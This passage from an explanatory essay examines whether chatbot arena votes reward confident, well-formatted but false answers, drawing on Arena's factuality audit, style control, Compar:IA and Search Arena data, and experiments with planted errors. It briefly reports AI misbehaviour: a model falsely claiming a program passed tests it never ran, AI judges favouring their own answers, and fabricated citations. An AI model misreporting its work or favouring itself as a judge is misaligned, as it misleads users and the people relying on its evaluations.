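The results also suggest that those mistakes helped the weaker models. Every battle set GPT-4-Turbo, one of the strongest models of the time, against a much weaker one. Against Llama-2-13B, GPT-4-Turbo won 81% of the time in the visitors' votes and 87% and 89% in the two students' votes. Against GPT-3.5-Turbo, it won 76% of the time with visitors and 83% and 89% with the students. Visitors favored the weaker model more than the students did in both cases, as one would expect if they missed some of its errors. On Arena's rating scale, moving from the visitors'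 81% against Llama-2-13B to the students' average of 88% widens GPT-4-Turbo's lead from about 250 points to about 350.

The sample was small, and these models are long out of date. GPT-4-Turbo was so far ahead that the better answer must often have been obvious, which is less true when two leading models compete today. This kind of check is also too slow to repeat on a large scale. At four minutes a battle, one person working full-time would need more than four years to check 130,000 battles, roughly the number of text battles in Arena's audit.

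### From claims to a factuality score

Arena introduced the audit as an optional setting on its leaderboards for text chat and for models that search the web. It has four steps:

1. Arena draws a random sample of battles.
2. It splits each answer into single claims and keeps those that are objective, unambiguous and possible to check on the web. The age of the US president qualifies, but whether the president is doing a good job does not.
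3. Search agents, which are AI systems that look things up online, estimate the probability that each claim is true. Arena adjusts these estimates using a set of claims whose truth it has already established, so that about 80% of the claims rated 0.8 should turn out to be true.
4. Arena averages the probabilities within each answer. The answer with the higher average wins, and a bigger gap makes for a stronger win.

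In the Saturn battle, answer A makes one claim, that Rhea is the second-largest moon. Suppose the agents rate it 0.98. Answer B's claim about Iapetus gets 0.02, but its accurate paragraph contains four more claims, each rated 0.98, so B averages 0.79. The gap in A's favour is 0.19. Arena converts gaps into results with an S-shaped curve:

result for A = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap/T))

A result of 1 is an outright win for A, and 0.5 is a tie. The number T determines how large a gap must be to count as a clear win, and Arena chooses it so that the factuality results vary as much as the visitors' votes. Most votes name a winner, so T probably has to be small enough to turn modest gaps into nearly outright wins. If T is 0.05, answer A's result is 0.98, which is almost a full win for Rhea in the audit even though the visitor voted for Iapetus.

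The average gives every claim the same weight, whether or not it answers the question. If B's paragraph contained nine accurate claims instead of four, B's average would rise to 0.88 and A's result would fall to 0.87, although B would still have named the wrong moon. A small error can even reverse the result. If answer A had added that Giovanni Cassini discovered Rhea in 1671, a year too early, half of its claims would be false, its average would fall to 0.50, and B would win almost outright. The audit therefore measures how truthful an answer's statements are on average, which isn't always the same as whether the answer is right.

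The check also leaves out some errors that matter a great deal to visitors. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) gives the example of a false report that a program passed all its tests, from a model that ran none of them. No web page could confirm or refute that report. The same must be true of many calculations, such as the total on a visitor's own shopping bill.

### Answers that make no claims

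A model could avoid every factual error by never stating a fact. Arena doesn't penalise this in the audit, which it designed to catch confident misstatements, and relies on visitors to vote against unhelpful answers. The rules are as follows:

| Which answers make checkable claims | Factuality result |
|---|---|
| Both | The higher average wins |
| One, and its claims are true overall | Tie |
| One, and its claims are false overall | The answer without claims wins |
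| Neither | None, but the visitor's vote still counts |

Suppose answer A had been only "I'm not sure, try an encyclopedia." If answer B had only named Iapetus, its single claim would be false and A would win. But B also includes a paragraph about the two hemispheres, and the four accurate statements there, which nobody asked for, raise the average for its claims to 0.79. Arena doesn't define "true overall", but if it means an average above one half, B would tie instead of losing.

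### Combining the audit with the votes

Arena fits one set of model scores to the votes and the factuality results together. As in ordinary Bradley-Terry fitting, the scores incur a penalty for making the recorded results improbable, but the penalty now has two parts:

total penalty = 0.75 × penalty on votes + 0.25 × penalty on factuality results

A small third term keeps the scores from becoming extreme. Visitors to the site cannot change the 25% factuality weight, but Arena's post shows how the scores would change at other weights. According to Arena, models that are not factual will be "essentially unable to top the leaderboard" at this weight.

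Whether a factuality audit changes the ranking depends on how inaccurate the popular model is. Plain and Polished, the two imaginary chatbots from earlier, met in battles where exactly one of them was right. Plain was right in 60% of them but won only 32% of the votes, so Polished led by 131 points. If the audit always gave the win to the chatbot that was right and had a weight of 25%, Plain's combined share would be 0.75 × 32% + 0.25 × 60%, or 39%. Polished would still lead by 78 points. Plain would overtake it only if the audit's weight exceeded 64%.

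If Plain were right in 90% of the battles, it would get 41% of the votes but lead with a combined share of 53%. A weight of 25% can correct the order when one model is far more accurate than the other, but may not when the difference is moderate.

Arena says it kept the weight low because its fact-checking is "very pedantic". A detailed answer that is 90% true may be more useful than a very short one that is entirely true, and Arena thinks people would prefer the short one only when the stakes are extremely high. That is a reasonable view of what most visitors want, but it is less reassuring for someone who can't tell which 10% of the detailed answer is false.

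### What the audit found

By its launch, the audit had labelled more than 2 million claims, over 1.3 million from about 130,000 text battles and the rest from about 40,000 search battles. At least one answer contained a checkable claim in 76% of the text battles and 88% of the search battles. Text answers averaged five claims each and search answers nearly ten.

The share of true claims was 87% in text battles and 89% in search battles. The text figure is somewhat higher because software sends prompts likely to need the web to the search models. At a rate of 87%, about half of all answers with five claims would contain at least one false claim if errors were independent. Errors probably cluster in some answers, which would make the share of answers with a false claim lower.

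Claims in mathematical tasks were largely true, and those in software, medicine and science were fairly reliable. Claims about law and government were the least reliable, although Arena describes the differences between fields as slight.

As the audit's factuality weight grows, OpenAI's GPT models and SpaceXAI's Grok models rise or stay level, while Anthropic's Claude models and Google's Gemini models fall or stay level. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 fall heavily. Most open-source models also fall, but exceptions include Mistral Medium 3.5 and a preview of Tencent's Hy3.

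Some newer models were less accurate than older ones. Visitors' preference scores have risen over time for nearly every provider, but only OpenAI's flagship models also improved steadily in factuality. Google's most factual models were still the Gemini 2.5 series, even though later Gemini models had replaced them. Grok 4.1 was much less factual than Grok 4, and later versions regained only some of that accuracy. By October 2026 Arena was already testing newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, so these comparisons may no longer hold.

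Most of the models that visitors like best lose points as the factuality weight grows. Some decline was likely whatever the voters did, because models at the top of one ranking tend to rank closer to the middle of another, even if the two measure unrelated things. The decline is therefore weaker evidence against the voters than it may seem.

### Accurate models and accurate votes

Across models, Arena found only a weak positive correlation between the preference score and the factuality score. The corresponding correlation in the mathematics study was 0.71. The difference may come partly from what each study counted as accurate. A wrong result makes a mathematics answer wrong, whereas one false claim among ten barely changes a factuality average. Arena suggests two other reasons for the weak correlation. A refusal contains no errors but does badly in the vote, and a long answer full of facts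 may win by seeming comprehensive while introducing mistakes.

Visitors may catch most errors in individual battles even when error rates and preference scores are only weakly correlated across models. Suppose two chatbots each make a serious factual error in one answer out of four. Even if visitors caught every error, each chatbot would gain as many votes from the other's mistakes as it lost through its own. Their preference scores could still differ for other reasons, such as tone, and no one could tell from the scores alone that visitors had caught the errors.

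Arena has not published how often visitors vote for the less truthful answer, though it has the data to calculate this. It could take the audited battles in which both answers made claims, leave out those with a negligible gap in factuality, and count how often a decisive vote went to the answer with the lower average.

Even that share would be hard to compare with the 26% or less from the mathematics votes, because an answer with a lower average isn't necessarily wrong. In the example with the mistaken discovery date, a visitor who voted for Rhea would have been right about the moon but would have chosen the less truthful answer by Arena's measure.

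### Errors in PRISM conversations

A much smaller study, *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026), looked at individual choices. It used PRISM, a dataset from 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers who answered a survey about AI and talked with language models. The researchers fact-checked 50 randomly chosen conversations, spending up to 30 minutes on each claim. If they found no reputable source in that time, they treated the claim as probably unsubstantiated.

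Most of the conversations were about recommendations, feelings, politics or morals. Only 12 responses contained factual claims, and 9 of those had at least one error. With so few responses, the true share with errors could be from about half to nine tenths. In two other cases, a model failed to help with a language-learning task after responding that it could.

Most of the errors were believable to a reader who didn't already know the subject. Answers gave slightly wrong numbers and credited real authors with books that don't exist. Some false statistics had been repeated so widely that even reputable reference works printed them. Two errors concerned health, including an underestimate of how many women die from pregnancy in the United States.

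In two conversations, the user voted for the answer with the most mistakes. The researchers don't say why, or in how many conversations they could compare the answers, so these two cases don't establish a rate.

Two other conversations show how much depends on the person judging. One user, an expert on Italian comics, kept testing the model until it made something up. Another asked whether COVID vaccines were safe and dismissed the accurate replies as propaganda, so a low detection rate can't fully explain votes against correct answers.

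The preference for error conflicted with what people said they wanted. When the survey asked how an AI should behave, 49% of the participants mentioned truthfulness, about twice as many as mentioned any other quality. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale argue that people who value truth may unknowingly make a model less truthful by choosing answers whose errors they can't see. The two cases make this plausible, although they did not train a model to test it.

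### Surge AI's 500 votes

Surge AI makes the much stronger accusation that visitors skim for a couple of seconds and reward confidence over accuracy. It reached this conclusion after disagreeing with 52% of the 500 votes it reviewed. Besides the cake pans, it cites a question about a line Dorothy speaks in *The Wizard of Oz*. The winning answer placed the line at her first sight of the Emerald City, while the losing answer correctly placed it at her arrival in Oz.

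In both examples, the answer with a factual error won, and a visitor could have checked Dorothy's line in the film. But two examples chosen to make a point don't show how common such votes are. Surge AI's 52% figure doesn't either, because the company barely describes its method and some of the disagreements may have been about taste.

It isn't clear whether 52% disagreement is high. If the reviewers had to choose between A and B, and only votes that named a winner were counted, random choices would have produced about 50% disagreement, so the visitors' choices would look no better than random. If the reviewers could also declare a tie, as visitors can, two unrelated sets of verdicts with Arena's usual mix of wins and ties would disagree about 66% of the time, so 52% would mean that the visitors and reviewers agreed more often than they would by chance.

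The Berkeley students disagreed with visitors much less, in 17% to 28% of cases. The large gaps in quality between their models would explain part of the difference. Surge AI may also have chosen harder prompts or applied different standards.

Readers debated the accusation in *LMArena is a cancer on AI*, a discussion that jumploops started on the technology forum Hacker News in January 2026. One noted that Surge AI's own product is expert review. Another pointed out that Arena asks visitors which answer fits their needs, and that they may need entertainment more than accuracy. A third said they asked only about niche subjects they knew perfectly, where mistakes are easy to spot, and assumed others did the same. Someone replied that there was no reason to think such a user was typical, but neither side had data.

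### Arena's response and the audit's own errors

Arena doesn't seem to have answered Surge AI directly. The research posts it listed up to October 2026 include no reply and no update to the audit. The closest thing to a response is the factuality leaderboard, which appeared about six months after the Hacker News discussion. Arena says the leaderboard addresses the worry that visitors will choose an answer full of false information because of its presentation. Style control, the older adjustment for length and formatting, addresses the same worry indirectly, whereas the audit looks for the false statements themselves.

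Arena conceded part of the criticism when it launched the audit. It wrote that checking facts by hand is slow and laborious, that votes may therefore not always reflect accuracy, and that people increasingly trust models on subjects they don't know. Arena also has a commercial interest in addressing the problem, since customers have less reason to pay for its evaluations if they think the rankings reward falsehoods.

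Outsiders appear to have published little criticism of the audit so far, and Arena has released few figures that would help them. Arena says it calibrated the search agents but gives no error rate for them. Calibration alone doesn't show that an agent can tell true claims from false ones. An agent that rated every text claim 0.87 would be well calibrated, since 87% of the claims are true. Readers can look through a sample of the extracted claims and spot odd verdicts, but they can't use it to estimate how common those verdicts are.

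Arena doesn't name the models behind the search agents, which matters because AI judges can favour their own work. In September 2026 Arena reported that they prefer their own responses 70% more often than people do. That finding concerns choosing between whole answers, and checking a claim against a web page depends less on preference. But if the agents share a developer with some of the models they check, they may also make some of the same factual errors, and those models would then look more factual than they are.

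## What winning answers look like in arena records

Few arena records show whether an answer was true, but many include the full text of both answers. Researchers can count the words, headings and bold phrases in each answer and estimate how strongly each feature is associated with winning, as Arena does in its style control.

### How style control works

The group that then ran the site introduced the method in August 2024. LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, the post that announced it, began with a puzzle. GPT-4o-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, ranked near the top, while Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than many users thought they deserved. LMSYS suspected that writing style was part of the reason and added it to the Bradley-Terry formula:

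P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ξ_A − ξ_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄))

Each z measures how far answer A differs from answer B in one feature. The four features are length in tokens (words or pieces of words) and the numbers of headers, bold passages and list items. Each γ is the weight of one feature in the votes. LMSYS fitted the weights and the model scores together. A model that wins mainly by writing long answers gets a lower score ξ, because the length term accounts for part of its success.

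The differences are relative. For length, the starting point is

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

which LMSYS then rescaled so that one unit is one standard deviation, roughly a typical difference between two answers. Dividing by the sum makes 20 tokens against 40 a large difference (−0.33) and 500 against 520 a tiny one (−0.02).

In the 2024 votes, length had a weight of 0.249, far above lists (0.031), headers (0.024) and bold text (0.019). This means that an answer one standard deviation longer had 28% higher odds of winning, so two otherwise equal models would split the votes 56 to 44. When LMSYS left length out of the formula, the weights rose to 0.111 for lists and 0.056 for bold text. Long answers tend to have more of both, so these weights then included part of the effect of length.

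The adjustment moved GPT-4o-mini from 6th place to 11th and xAI's Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th. Claude 3 Opus climbed from 16th to 10th, and on hard prompts Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose into a tie for first.

The Saturn battle shows how the adjustment affects a single vote. Suppose the answer "Rhea" is 5 tokens long, the answer about Iapetus is 95, and one standard deviation is 0.3. The relative difference in length is −0.9, or three standard deviations. If the two models are otherwise equal, the length term cuts the Rhea answer's expected chance of winning from 50% to 32%. The vote for Iapetus is then more expected, so it shifts the scores with a weight of 0.32 instead of 0.5. This reduces the effect of the mistaken vote only because the mistaken answer was the longer one. If the short answer had named Iapetus and the long one Rhea, style control would have discounted a correct vote for Rhea by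 the same amount.

Style control has been the default view of Arena's leaderboard since May 2025, according to Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RSI Arena*. The same method can adjust for anything else that is measured. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added the number of emoji and five levels of tone, from very negative to very positive. In May 2026 Arena added terms for two biases in votes that it had begun to collect during ordinary chats, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). Those voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Scale AI's rival arena also adjusts for loading time, according to its *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*.

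The weights vary from one set of votes to the next. In the study by Huang and colleagues, ten AI agents each trained a chatbot from the same starting model, and visitors voted on the results. The longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes. It won 57% when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other answer and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long. Yet in the fitted formula, lists (0.29) and bold text (0.22) had more weight than length (0.17), the reverse of LMSYS's result. When visitors voted on retrained versions of the chatbots shortly afterwards, length had the largest weight (0.39) and bold text had no weight. The samples are small and the margins of error are wide, but these differences are a reason not to treat any one set of weights as a fixed human taste.

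### French votes and outside benchmarks

A much larger set of votes comes from Compar:IA, an arena that the French government opened to the public in October 2024. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 decisive votes on conversations in French. Zilinskas works for Compar:IA, and the other two are at the Université Paris Dauphine. They reconstructed the text each voter had seen when they voted and measured its formatting, length, readability, sentence structure and vocabulary. They had every measurement for 127,092 of the votes, covering 116 models, and could analyse all the features together for those votes.

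Vocabulary variety had one of the most consistent links with winning. The researchers measured it by sliding a 50-word window along each answer and averaging the share of distinct words inside it, so repetitive answers score low. An answer one standard deviation more varied had 16.8% higher odds of winning. The same increase was associated with 11.0% higher odds for bold text and 8.3% for length. In a single battle between two evenly matched models, these modest advantages would raise a 50% chance of winning to about 54%, 53% and 52%, respectively.

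The estimate for each feature depends heavily on which other features are in the formula. When bold text was considered alone, it was associated with 27% higher odds of winning. The figure fell to 19% when the researchers added the other kinds of formatting, and to 11% when they also added length and language. Longer answers tend to have more bold text and lists, so it is hard to tell from the votes which of these features matters.

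Bold text was associated with winning in all 14 subjects that had enough votes to analyse separately. The link was strongest in politics and government (64% higher odds) and in law and justice (44%), and weakest in education (15%). Arena's factuality audit found claims about law and government the least reliable, so layout may matter most where chatbots make the most false claims. But the two results come from different sites, and Zilinskas and colleagues caution against giving much weight to the order of the subjects, because some of the groups are small.

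Removing the effect of all the measured features from the scores moved 36 of the 116 models by ten places or more. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, whose answers are heavily formatted, fell 48 places, and the more concise GPT-5.3 rose 43. Compar:IA's public leaderboard has its own, simpler style control, which had just as large an effect on a few well-known models. In July 2026, it moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium 2508 from 2nd to 28th.

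The adjusted ranking fits the belief that GPT-5.3 is the better model, but that belief comes from other rankings and general reputation, so it can't confirm the adjustment. For an outside check, the researchers compared three versions of the Compar:IA ranking with seven benchmarks that don't use arena votes. The table gives the rank correlations, where 1 means two rankings have the same order and 0 means they are unrelated.

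| Benchmark | Models compared | Unadjusted ranking | Formatting removed | All measured features removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index (broad ability) | 38 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 32 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| LiveBench (mixed tasks) | 17 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 13 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 12 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
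| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 10 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Aider Polyglot (code editing) | 10 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.54 |

Adjusting the rankings for formatting lowered their agreement with all seven benchmarks, and adjusting for all the style features lowered it with six. If style control mainly removed a bias, agreement should have risen. These results don't prove that the adjustment makes the rankings worse, because the margin of error on every benchmark includes no change, and the seven comparisons share many models, so they aren't independent evidence. The broadest comparison also omits GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium 2508, so it can't test the most striking moves on the public leaderboard.

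Huang and colleagues found a similar result for their ten chatbots. Progress on benchmarks had a correlation of 0.73 with visitors' ratings before style control and 0.72 after it. Neither study gives reason to think that adjusting a ranking for style makes it a better guide to which models answer correctly. But both studies compare each model's overall rating with its test scores, and a model can do well on graduate-level science questions and still give wrong answers to the questions visitors ask.

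### Citations that voters rewarded

A citation looks like evidence that an answer is true, and a reader can count citations without opening any of them. In March 2025 the researchers behind Arena opened a section for models that search the web and cite the pages they use. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) analysed 12,652 votes on 13 models from the section's first seven weeks in *Search Arena*. They included citation features in the same kind of formula as style control. An answer with one standard deviation more citations had 23% higher odds of winning.

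The researchers then checked whether the cited pages supported the text. For about 800 conversations, an AI model split the answers into claims, read the page cited for each claim, and labelled the page as supporting, irrelevant to, or contradicting the claim. Human experts checked some of the labels. The number of supporting citations and the number of irrelevant ones had nearly the same weight, 0.29 and 0.27. Contradicting citations had no clear effect. In the Saturn battle, citing a page about Saturn's rings for the accurate paragraph on Iapetus's two hemispheres would have been associated with winning about as strongly as citing a page that describes the hemispheres.

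Miroyan and colleagues conclude that users are "not sensitive to relevance and quality of the cited sources". The evidence fits that conclusion, but it doesn't show that voters rewarded false statements, because a claim with an irrelevant citation may still be true. In the irrelevant cases the researchers read, some models had cited loosely related pages or drawn inferences slightly beyond the source, and others had made up a connection. Answers with many citations may also cover more ground, which the researchers left for later work. If contradicting citations were rare, 800 conversations may have been too few to detect a penalty for them.

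Length also mattered less for simple factual questions, where its weight was 0.16, compared with 0.33 across all votes, so voters' preferences seem to depend on the task. In August 2025 Arena decided that style worked differently in search than in ordinary chat, and it returned to plain Bradley-Terry scores as the search leaderboard's default while it studied the difference.

### Researchers as voters

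People with scientific training showed a different pattern in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, August 2026), which analysed two sets of votes on answers to scientific questions. In SciArena, 102 researchers judged 12,249 pairs of answers from 23 models. In ResearchQA, 31 annotators with doctoral-level training judged 169 pairs from two models. The analysis adjusted for answer length and for how much of the content was unique to one answer.

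Increasing the number of citations by one standard deviation lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points in SciArena and 6.5 in ResearchQA. But the judges preferred answers that drew on several papers to those that cited the same paper repeatedly. Variety in the sources added 1.8 points in SciArena and 11.7 in ResearchQA.

The ResearchQA judges also penalised mismatched references, by 10.1 points per standard deviation. A mismatch here is a number in the text with no entry in the reference list, or an entry in the list that the text never cites, so a reader can find one without opening any of the papers. The penalty shows that these judges looked at the references, whereas the Search Arena votes don't show that ordinary visitors did. Hou and colleagues didn't check the claims against the papers, so it is unknown whether the judges would have caught a real paper cited for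 something it doesn't contain.

So the two studies don't contradict each other. Search Arena's voters were members of the public from 136 countries who asked about whatever they liked, and only a fifth of their prompts were simple factual questions. SciArena's judges had research training, judged only scientific answers, and could look at the cited sources. Their training may explain why long strings of citations didn't impress them. The task may also explain it, because both models worked from the same set of retrieved papers, so an extra citation added less.

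Experts still had some preferences for presentation. Length had no clear effect in SciArena, but in ResearchQA an answer one standard deviation longer was 21 points more likely to win. Hou and colleagues warn that even experts can be lazy in judging citations, and suggest giving them explicit criteria and tools that show the relevant passage of each source.

### Distraction or a sign of quality

These records are consistent with two explanations for why well-presented answers tend to win. Voters may favour headings, length and citations regardless of content, in which case a well-presented mistake can beat a plain correct answer. Or better answers may tend to be longer and better organised, in which case voters who choose them are responding at least partly to real quality.

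Some of the evidence favours distraction. The near-equal weights for supporting and irrelevant citations are hard to explain if voters were checking sources. When both answers in a mathematics battle were correct, visitors still picked a winner more than half the time, and correctness can't have been the reason. In the French votes, bold text was associated with 15.8% higher odds of winning when people voted after one exchange, but only 3.1% higher odds when they voted after several. People may rely on layout until they know more about the two models. But users choose whether to continue a conversation, and those who do may differ in other ways.

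Other evidence suggests that voters are rewarding quality. LMSYS noted that writing out the steps of a reasoning problem makes an answer longer and also more likely to be right. Among the shorter French answers, an extra standard deviation of length went with 45% higher odds of winning, compared with 6% among the longer ones. Very short answers often leave something out, which would help explain the difference, whereas voters who simply liked length would presumably reward it in both groups. Huang and colleagues interpret their votes in the same way. The chatbot with the best score on a mathematics competition came eighth of ten with visitors, which they attribute to its habit of reasoning at length out of sight and then giving a short or hurried answer. A positive tone may also go with quality, as Arena acknowledged when it began adjusting for tone.

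Neither account can be ruled out from votes and texts alone, even with unlimited data. Imagine two arenas where every battle has one correct and one wrong answer, and one formatted and one plain answer:

| | Arena 1 | Arena 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Formatted answer is the correct one | 50% | 75% |
| Voters who notice the error and choose the correct answer | 20% | 40% |
| Other voters who choose the formatted answer | 62.5% | 50% |
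| **Formatted answer wins** | **60%** | **60%** |
| Correct answer wins | 60% | 70% |

In Arena 1, formatting is unrelated to correctness, but it sways voters who miss the error. In Arena 2, formatting sways no one, and formatted answers win because they are more often right and some voters notice. An analyst who sees only the text and the votes would find that formatted answers win 60% of the time in both arenas, and would give formatting the same weight, about 0.41, in each. Removing that weight would correct a bias in Arena 1, but in Arena 2 it would discount wins that formatted answers got by being right.

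Checking which answers are correct would distinguish the two arenas. In Arena 1, correct answers win 70% of the time when they are formatted and 50% when they are plain. In Arena 2, they win 70% of the time either way. Arena could make a similar comparison using the battles in its factuality audit. The other solution is an experiment that changes only the presentation of an answer, not its content. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials, and two years later Zilinskas and colleagues were still urging arenas to do so. Until arenas run these trials, Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the adjusted and unadjusted rankings side by side. The gap between them shows how much a model's place depends on presentation, but not which place is right.

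### After the style is gone

Even if style affected votes only by distracting voters, and style control removed that effect perfectly, the scores would still fall short of what a well-informed crowd would produce. In the earlier example of two imaginary chatbots, Plain was more accurate but trailed Polished by 131 points with voters who noticed only 30% of errors. Without the pull of presentation, Plain would lead by 21 points with the same voters and by 70 with voters who recognised every error.

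The missing 49 points come from the 70% of errors that voters didn't notice, not from style, and no adjustment to those votes can show what the voters would have chosen had they known the answer. The correction puts the better chatbot ahead in this example, so it can be worth making. But the lead it leaves is smaller and less certain, and a preference for something nobody measured, such as a confident tone, could easily reverse it.

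Style control also has nothing to adjust for when two answers look alike. If both chatbots had answered the question about Saturn with only the name of a moon, their answers would not have differed in headers, lists or bold text, and would have differed little in length. If a visitor had then picked Iapetus because it sounded familiar, the vote would have counted in full.

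## Experiments with planted errors and altered tone

If the visitor who asked about Saturn's moons votes for Iapetus, they may have missed the error. They may also have known Iapetus was wrong and voted for the answer anyway because of its paragraph about the moon's two hemispheres, or not known which moon was larger and chosen the answer that sounded more confident. The vote doesn't show which, but researchers can get closer to the reason by planting the errors themselves, telling readers which statements are false, or changing an answer's tone.

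The formula d + (1 − d)q assumes that everyone who notices an error votes against it. To allow for people who notice and don't mind, let c be the share of noticers who vote against the error, and let the others vote on presentation like everyone else. Then

P(correct wins) = dc + (1 − dc)q

A crowd that notices 30% of errors and votes against all of those produces the same results as one that notices 60% and votes against half of those. If people who miss an error vote for the more confident-sounding answer, q rises when correct answers tend to sound more confident and falls when wrong answers do.

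### Errors that readers miss

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 write 12 answers to each of 40 general questions, such as how to deal with stress. The answers differed in length (about 100 or 50 words), in the number and seriousness of factual errors, and in spelling and grammar. The major errors were obvious. One answer about stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", an invented mixture of flute-playing and yoga.

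The crowd was 377 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, who made about 5,280 comparisons. Twenty people with at least a master's degree, whom the study calls experts, judged 200 of the same pairs. GPT-4 and Claude-1 also served as judges. The table gives the resulting ratings for some of the versions, on a scale used in chess, with each version starting at 1,000.

| Version of the answer | Crowd | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
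|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, long | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| Correct, short | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
| Correct, long, with bad grammar | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |
| Several minor errors, long | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| Several major errors, long | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |

The crowd rated long answers with major errors 55 points above short correct ones, which means the wrong answer would win about 58% of the time. Among the experts, the short correct answer would win 69% of the time.

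Comparing two long answers removes the effect of length. A correct long answer would beat a long answer with major errors 59% of the time with the crowd and 83% of the time with the experts. If presentation favoured neither side, dc was about 0.19 for the crowd and 0.65 for the experts. These figures are rough because ties count as half a win and each version appeared in only about 33 of the experts' comparisons.

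The crowd might have noticed the errors and forgiven them, so Wu and Aji also asked for separate judgements of accuracy, helpfulness and language. On accuracy alone, the crowd gave short correct answers 963 points and short answers with major errors 955, which is almost the same. Anyone who had noticed the advice about coffee and excused it should have marked it down for accuracy. Most of the workers therefore seem to have missed the errors, perhaps because they weren't reading closely. The experts did much better, although they weren't specialists and the questions needed no special knowledge, so care may have mattered more than expertise.

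People miss many errors even when asked to look for them. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, recruited workers on Prolific, a site for paid research participants, to mark errors in news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides written by language models. The researchers told them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The workers reported a factual error in 4.3% of the answers written in the models' ordinary tone. The researchers carefully marked a sample themselves and found one in 20.3%.

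Carelessness can't be the whole explanation. As an attention check earlier in the study, Hosking and colleagues included answers to a different prompt, and the workers rated these below the other answer in the pair more than 97% of the time. The workers could spot an irrelevant answer just by reading, without the search usually needed to spot a wrong date. They also marked the misplaced answers as less factual, although answering the wrong prompt doesn't make a product description less true. A bad overall impression seems to have influenced their judgement of the facts, and a good impression could likewise make a well-written mistake seem more factual. Consistent with this, *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that evaluators recognised fewer errors as chatbots' answers became more plausible and fluent.

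### Errors that readers tolerate

In *Fool Me, Fool Me*, Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria (2024) told participants which ChatGPT answers were false, so a failure to notice the errors could not explain a preference for those answers. They ran four experiments with 300 Mechanical Turk workers. In one, 71 workers chose between two replies to a question about a recent event. One reply admitted that ChatGPT might not know, and the other confidently gave false information. Although the instructions explained this, the workers chose the false reply in 70% of 355 choices.

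Another 80 workers made the same kind of choice and then judged whether a sentence in the reply they had picked was true or false, with a 30-second wait if they were wrong. They chose the falsehood 68% of the time, and in 85% of those cases they judged the sentence correctly, so most seem to have understood what they were choosing. Yet the same workers gave an average rating of 4.8 out of 5 to the statement that ChatGPT should provide only accurate information, and 1.25 to the statement that it should provide information even if it is incorrect.

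In the other two experiments, workers chose between marked and unmarked versions of the same ChatGPT answer. The marked version had true statements in bold and underlined, and false ones crossed out in grey. Workers preferred the unmarked version 60% of the time, or 51% when they knew that a true-or-false question would follow. This is weaker evidence that people tolerate falsehood, because both versions contained the same false statements, and workers could use the markings to identify them and then choose the unmarked version because it looked tidier. Workers commented that the unmarked version looked neater and that the marked one was better for checking facts.

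Even the 70% figure may not apply to people with a real question. The workers in that experiment hadn't asked for the information, and neither reply told them anything useful. Unlike a worker earning 50 cents for the whole task, someone who wants to know who won an election has a reason to reject a false name.

The closest recent counterpart is *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro write correct answers, answers with deliberate errors, and refusals for 36 questions about subjects such as health, law and finance. Each of 599 Prolific participants saw one reply to each of 18 questions. They rated every reply from 1 to 5 for satisfaction, and rated the answers, but not the refusals, for accuracy on the same scale. Participants were most satisfied with correct answers. They rated the wrong answers as less accurate, but were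 still more satisfied with them than with refusals. Refusals that gave no reason scored about 1.2 for satisfaction. Giving a reason raised this to 1.9 when refusals were rare, but made little difference when they were frequent.

Nahar and colleagues take this to mean that people recognise wrong answers as less accurate and still prefer them to no answer. But similar averages could also arise if nobody tolerated an error they had noticed. In the group that saw no refusals, satisfaction averaged roughly 3.8 for correct answers and 3.0 for wrong ones. If 30% of readers spotted an error and rated their satisfaction at 1.3, the same as for a refusal, while the other 70% thought the answer was correct and gave it 3.8, the average would again be about 3.0. Average accuracy ratings would also fall. The experiments in which workers knew which reply was false are therefore better evidence of tolerance,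 although they used an older model and the stakes were low.

Wu and Aji used GPT-4 as a judge, and its written reasons gave clearer evidence that it tolerated factual errors. It sometimes identified the errors in a long answer and still preferred that answer to a short correct one. Unlike the human experts, it also rated long answers with major factual errors above correct answers with bad grammar.

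### How much errors cost in real votes

*Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) looked for the same effects in about 5,200 votes from Chatbot Arena, rather than in an experiment with planted errors. The researchers used GPT-4-Turbo to compare the answers on 29 traits, including friendliness, length and the number of minor, moderate and severe errors. They then fitted a formula, much like the one behind style control, to estimate how often an answer wins if it is better on one trait and equal on the others.

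| The winning answer has fewer | Arena voters | GPT-4-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Minor errors | 49% | 50% |
| Moderate errors | 52% | 58% |
| Severe errors | 63% | 76% |

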